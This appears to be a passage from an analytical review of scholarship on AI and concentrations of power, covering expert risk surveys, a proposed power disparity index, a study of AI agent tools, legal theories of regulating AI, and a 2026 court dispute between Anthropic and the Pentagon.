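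The experts behind the 18% figure may have had quite different events in mind, because the survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 25%. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. People worried about AI may also be more willing to answer such a survey.

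Between the two scenarios, mitigation takes about ten points off the risk from competitive dynamics but only seven off the risk from power centralization, even though power centralization starts higher. One expert's explanation was that the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. Across most of the risks, the experts gave the main responsibility to developers and governments, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. For power centralization, this amounts to relying on the groups likely to gain power to prevent it from being centralized.

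Liu would probably object to a list that makes power one of 24 entries, with others for inequality, competition and weapons. In *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* he hoped that the concept of power would unify separate responses to AI. Listing the risks separately makes them easier to compare, but it also makes it harder to see that a company's power might be the reason a government fails to deal with several of the others.

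### An index of who has power over whom

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, including Lazar, propose a way to track power directly. They discuss earlier work by Lazar and Lukes but do not cite Liu. They reject a single number for a company's total power because power is a relation, and the same company may have a lot of power over a university and much less over a government. They would measure each relation separately, using categories that come largely from Dahl.

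Suppose a technology company offers a university free computing time for research on the company's models. The computing time is the *base* of the company's power, and the offer is its *means*. The *scope* is the part of the university's behaviour the company can affect, here its choice of research topics. If the offer raises the chance that a laboratory studies those models from 20% to 50%, the *degree* of power is 30 percentage points. The index would also include the cost to the company of making the offer and the cost to the university of accepting it.

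Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each has some power over the other three, which makes twelve relations, and measuring each in six ways would give 72 entries. They think the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the spread of capable models. But the index is only a design, and they want a panel of experts to choose the groups, indicators and data sources. Nobody can yet use it to check whether power is becoming more concentrated.

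Even a finished index would miss some of what worries Liu. Dahl's categories work best when one actor changes what another does, and less well when power keeps an issue off the agenda. Kim and colleagues say they could extend the framework to cover this. A harder problem is that they define power as a relation "among human actors". If all four groups handed their decisions to AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the disparities between the groups might shrink while all of them lost control.

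### Have structural risks materialised?

The strongest statement on the other side concerns AI agents, systems that can use software tools to act, for example by sending an email or making a payment. Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *How are AI agents used?* that the structural risks of agents "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". Stein makes this claim in the background to the study, without a citation, and did not test it with the data collected for the study, which covers 177,436 publicly available tools for agents.

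Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of public servers offering payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. About two thirds of all the tools were for software development and other IT work.

Download figures don't show whether an agent ever used a tool, what happened if it did, or who was affected. Stein has these figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and the study excludes the private tools that companies build for themselves. Its data could not have shown whether workers had lost bargaining power or a government had come to depend on its suppliers. The figures also come from a period of very fast growth, so findings that were true in February 2026 could soon be out of date.

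Stein's account of how the harm would arise resembles Liu's argument about cars. Agents with similar training tend to act alike, so if many of them managed people's savings, they might all withdraw money at once and cause a bank run, even though one person's agent would do little damage by itself. Stein concludes that the large rise in action tools may increase structural risks, but does not identify any such bank run.

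Stein later qualifies the remark, noting that some structural changes are "already visible" in the job market for entry-level software developers. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would begin with changes of this kind, though a weaker market for junior programmers is far from the disempowerment of humanity. Counting tools would not reveal such changes.

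## From 2020: what law can do about the power of AI

If AI can do harm without a malfunction or a culprit, lawmakers have to decide what a law against that harm would regulate. Liu took up this question with Matthijs Maas, John Danaher and three other legal scholars in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*. They think lawmakers only react to problems, dealing with each one separately as it appears.

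Their main example is deepfakes, AI-generated fakes that are hard to tell from real recordings. The technique appeared in 2017, and public debate soon focused on two dangers, fake pornography and fake recordings of politicians. In 2019 Virginia banned the use of deepfakes in nonconsensual pornography, and California and China followed with their own bans. Liu and colleagues call such laws an important step but find five faults with regulating AI one domain at a time.

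1. Attention follows publicity. Lawmakers reacted to the most shocking fakes, although cruder editing could already mislead people and fake text may be more useful for propaganda.
2. The laws treat symptoms. A ban on one kind of forgery does nothing about the wider influence of digital technology on what people perceive.
3. Lawmakers have no common framework for sorting problems, so they struggle to tell a superficial one from a structural one. With such a framework, they could have dealt with deepfakes and other computer-generated propaganda together from the start.
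4. Immediate problems crowd out indirect ones. The worst effect of deepfakes may be that people stop trusting any recording, which lets a politician caught on a genuine one call it a fake.
5. Each solution assumes that the technology will stand still. Early detection methods relied on the fact that people in deepfakes did not blink, and within months new techniques had corrected this.

The point about distrust is the most persuasive, because no ban on particular forgeries could deal with it. But a woman whose face somebody has put into a pornographic video needs a law against such videos more than she needs a general theory of AI. A legislature can pass that narrow law first and then work on the broader problem. Liu and colleagues fear that it will stop after the first step, because lawmakers who have dealt with the latest symptom may consider the problem solved.

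### Development, displacement and destruction

Their own model starts from affordances, the actions that a technology makes possible for a particular user. Borrowing from the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu, they describe three reasons why people may not yet be doing something: nobody has invented the means, nobody has noticed that it is possible, or people have scruples about it. For example, governments wanted to watch whole populations long before sensors and AI made this practical. An AI system may have a security flaw that nobody has found. Interrogators could use AI to make torture more effective, but moral norms deter them.

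The law may have to respond whenever one of these obstacles disappears. Years after a technology is invented, people can notice a new use for it or lose their scruples about a known one. A regulator who watches only for new products would miss both changes.

The model contains three kinds of response. In legal *development*, lawmakers adapt existing rules. In *displacement*, officials use the technology itself to enforce or replace the law. In *destruction*, parts of the legal order decay or break. Drones have led to all three. Legislators need to settle who is liable for a crash and where drones may not fly, police can use drones for surveillance, and gangs can use them to smuggle drugs past the usual controls.

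Development works better for some problems than for others. Some scholars argue that a loophole in American company law lets people set up a company that an AI system controls. A legislature could close the loophole with an ordinary amendment. The human right to work would be much harder to repair, because it assumes that societies will go on needing most people's labour.

Displacement is closest to Liu's 2018 claim that AI weakens the checks on power. YouTube's Content ID software, for example, automatically screens videos for copyrighted material. When software enforces a rule this way, fewer disputes reach a judge, and people have fewer chances to argue that the rule is wrong or does not apply to them. Liu and colleagues warn that it is possible to "win the legal battle, but lose the regulatory war". Lawmakers might update a statute perfectly while software takes over the decisions the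 statute was supposed to govern.

Lawmakers can use the model as a checklist, but not to decide where to start. Liu and colleagues criticise the legal scholar Jack Balkin on similar grounds. Balkin wants regulators to ask which features of social life a technology makes more prominent, and they object that he offers no way to rank the answers. Their own model covers only changes that shake the foundations of the law, but they admit that nobody can define such changes precisely.

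### Problems that human rights law does not recognise

In *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections* (2021), Liu moves from how lawyers solve problems to how they find them. He considers the familiar human rights issues the easiest, because human rights lawyers already recognise them, and thinks the problems nobody has yet identified are worse. He therefore recommends that lawyers deliberately think about AI in ways that exclude human rights law and see which harms they notice.

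Legal scholars could look for harms that fall below the law's thresholds. The European Court of Human Rights treats conduct as inhuman or degrading only if it reaches a minimum severity. A system that slightly humiliates ten million people might never reach that level in any one case.

In work with Maas, Liu contrasts this search with two more common attitudes. Some officials apply existing rules to a new problem and deny that it is really new. Others accept that they need new tools but take the problem for granted. Liu and Maas want officials to ask first whether they have picked the right problem.

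The drawback is that lawyers can imagine far more problems than anyone could prepare for. In the 1960s international lawyers proposed a treaty on the centre of the Earth, and in the 1970s others wanted to regulate weather control. Liu and colleagues suggest such efforts may be more prudent than they look, but warn that a treaty can limit the law to the problems its drafters foresaw.

Liu's other recommendation is to end human rights law's monopoly on addressing harm. In 2017 he and Zawieska wanted to add another set of human rights as a further slice in the Swiss cheese model, but by 2021 he wanted slices of different kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI wrongs 1,000 people a year and human rights law misses 300 of them. A second set of rights might catch only 30 of those 300, because it relies on the same courts and the same idea of a victim. A safety inspectorate that can act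 without a complaint might also miss 30% of all wrongs, but for unrelated reasons, so it would catch 210 of the 300. That would leave 90 people without help, compared with 270 under the extra rights.

This is a clear improvement on the 2017 proposal, which depended on the new rights not having the same gaps as the old ones. It also makes it less important whether human rights law can ever be adapted to AI.

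### Reading a statute to a horse

Veitch would expect most of these barriers to fail. In the first of two stages he describes, which he calls "venture legalism", companies use the law to their advantage while they build AI. For instance, they collect text and images from the internet to train their models, and copyright holders object. A court can settle this dispute because the collecting is either legal or illegal. In the second stage, the trained systems reason and act independently of the people who built them, and Veitch thinks the distinction between legal and illegal no longer applies. He calls this "a-legality", a term from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl.

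AI agents are not legal persons, so Veitch considers it a category mistake to apply legal norms to them. Punishment does not work on them either. Even an authoritarian state cannot jail an AI agent or appeal to its loyalty, so he expects dictators to have no more control over AI than democracies do.

But an AI agent doesn't have to understand the law for courts to deal with the harm it causes. If a horse tramples a neighbour's garden, a court can make the owner pay, and legislators can treat a company that runs an AI agent in much the same way. Veitch gives the harder example of agents that run on a blockchain (a record shared among many computers) and manage their own money. Even then, somebody launched the agent and somebody owns the computers. Finding these people in several countries could be slow and expensive, which would make the law harder to enforce, but the distinction between legal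 and illegal would still apply to the agent.

Veitch also mentions that the EU's AI Act does not cover military, defence and national security uses. Governments chose to leave this large gap, and nothing about the technology forced them to. His argument is more convincing as a warning about what powerful states and companies will allow than as an account of what law can do.

### A balance among four actors

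Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are more hopeful. They want their four actors (people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems) to check one another. Their model is constitutional government, which separates powers among branches and, in a federation, divides them between the federation and its states. They list five forms of power: economic, epistemic (control of information), narrative (influence over how people interpret information), authoritative and physical. AI's power is currently most obvious in the epistemic and narrative forms.

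Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also argue that AI's authority is fragile because it is borrowed. In 2020, with school exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades. It systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. An algorithm cannot explain a mistake, apologise or promise to do better, as a minister can. They therefore want audits, oversight bodies and ways to contest decisions, so that people remain answerable for what AI systems decide.

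These are sensible proposals, but they don't require a fourth actor. In the A-level case, the government gave the algorithm its authority and withdrew it when enough people protested, so the check that worked was on the government. A balance of power also needs actors that are reasonably independent of each other. Companies build and run many of the most advanced AI systems, so a constitution that recognised AI as a separate actor might in practice give those companies a second share of power.

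### What a court can work with

Judges and regulators may find this too abstract. A judge needs a defendant, a duty the defendant broke and someone the breach wronged, so she cannot simply order a company to be less powerful. An agency needs a definition of what it may inspect and forbid.

In the 1990s Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made a related objection to internet law. He compared it to a "law of the horse", a collection of every rule involving horses, and thought people would learn more from studying general rules. Negligence and contract law already apply to cars, weapons and lending, and courts adapt them case by case. Liu and colleagues concede that such gradual change can make a legal system surprisingly resilient.

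They side mostly with Lawrence Lessig, who answered Easterbrook that law regulates behaviour alongside social norms, markets and the design of technology. Lessig's examples also show that a law about power can be precise. When the move to digital telephone networks made wiretapping harder in the United States, the government required telephone companies to choose network designs that made it easier. The law had identifiable defendants and a clear duty, even though its purpose was to decide who would have power over the network. The example is uncomfortable because the law protected the government's own power.

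Lawmakers can do the same for people with little power, often through procedure. In the car lease case, they could require the lender to warn the borrower and hear her reply before its software disables the car. If the lender did not, she could sue without proving that the software was inaccurate. Lawmakers could use the concept of power to decide that such a duty is needed, and the judge would only have to apply it.

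This answers the objection when one company makes an identifiable decision. It helps less when several manufacturers' cars gradually converge on the same crash rule, because there is no decision to contest. An agency could still require every manufacturer to report whom its cars hit, and then set a common rule.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Notice and a chance to reply are also at issue in a legal dispute that tests whether checks on power are eroding. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, refused to relax contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared on 27 February that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.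 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that the Pentagon made two designations under different statutes. Two courts therefore dealt with closely related cases and reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that Hegseth had violated the statute he relied on. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, she found the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech.

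In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute in that case lets agencies exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Writing for the majority, Judge Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. He held that the government had dropped Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not to punish the company for its views on regulation.

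On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic still had no answer on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. The full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

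The case offers some evidence that legal checks are eroding, though they still work. The statute lets an agency act first and hear the supplier afterwards if the matter is urgent, and only one court can review the decision. The majority thought Anthropic had received a fair hearing, whereas Anthropic says Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. But the company obtained an injunction within weeks of suing and a judgment within months, and it can still appeal.

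AI did not create the weakness either, since Congress passed the statute in 2018 and an agency could use it against suppliers of other information technology. The case better fits Liu's other suggestion, that AI exposes shortcomings that nothing had tested before. A law against sabotage suggests a hidden enemy, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Few suppliers sell a product that may refuse an order, so courts have probably had little reason to ask whether an open refusal counts as manipulation.

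The dispute involves three relations of power, and the courts are ruling directly on only one.

| Who has power | Over whom | How |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Anthropic | It can exclude the company from military contracts |
| Anthropic | Military users of Claude | It can build in restrictions and refuse contract terms |
| The government | People it watches or targets | It can use AI for surveillance or in weapons |

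The designation is power *over* an AI company, of a kind that governments have long had over their suppliers. Liu's argument is mainly about power that people exercise *through* AI, as in the other two rows. The people in the last row are under the loop and are not parties to the case, although the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still look for a supplier that accepts its terms. And if a company's refusal is what mainly protects people from surveillance, that protection lasts only as long as the company keeps refusing. Lazar's objection to Apple and Google's control over contact tracing also applies to Anthropic, which nobody elected to decide what an army may do.
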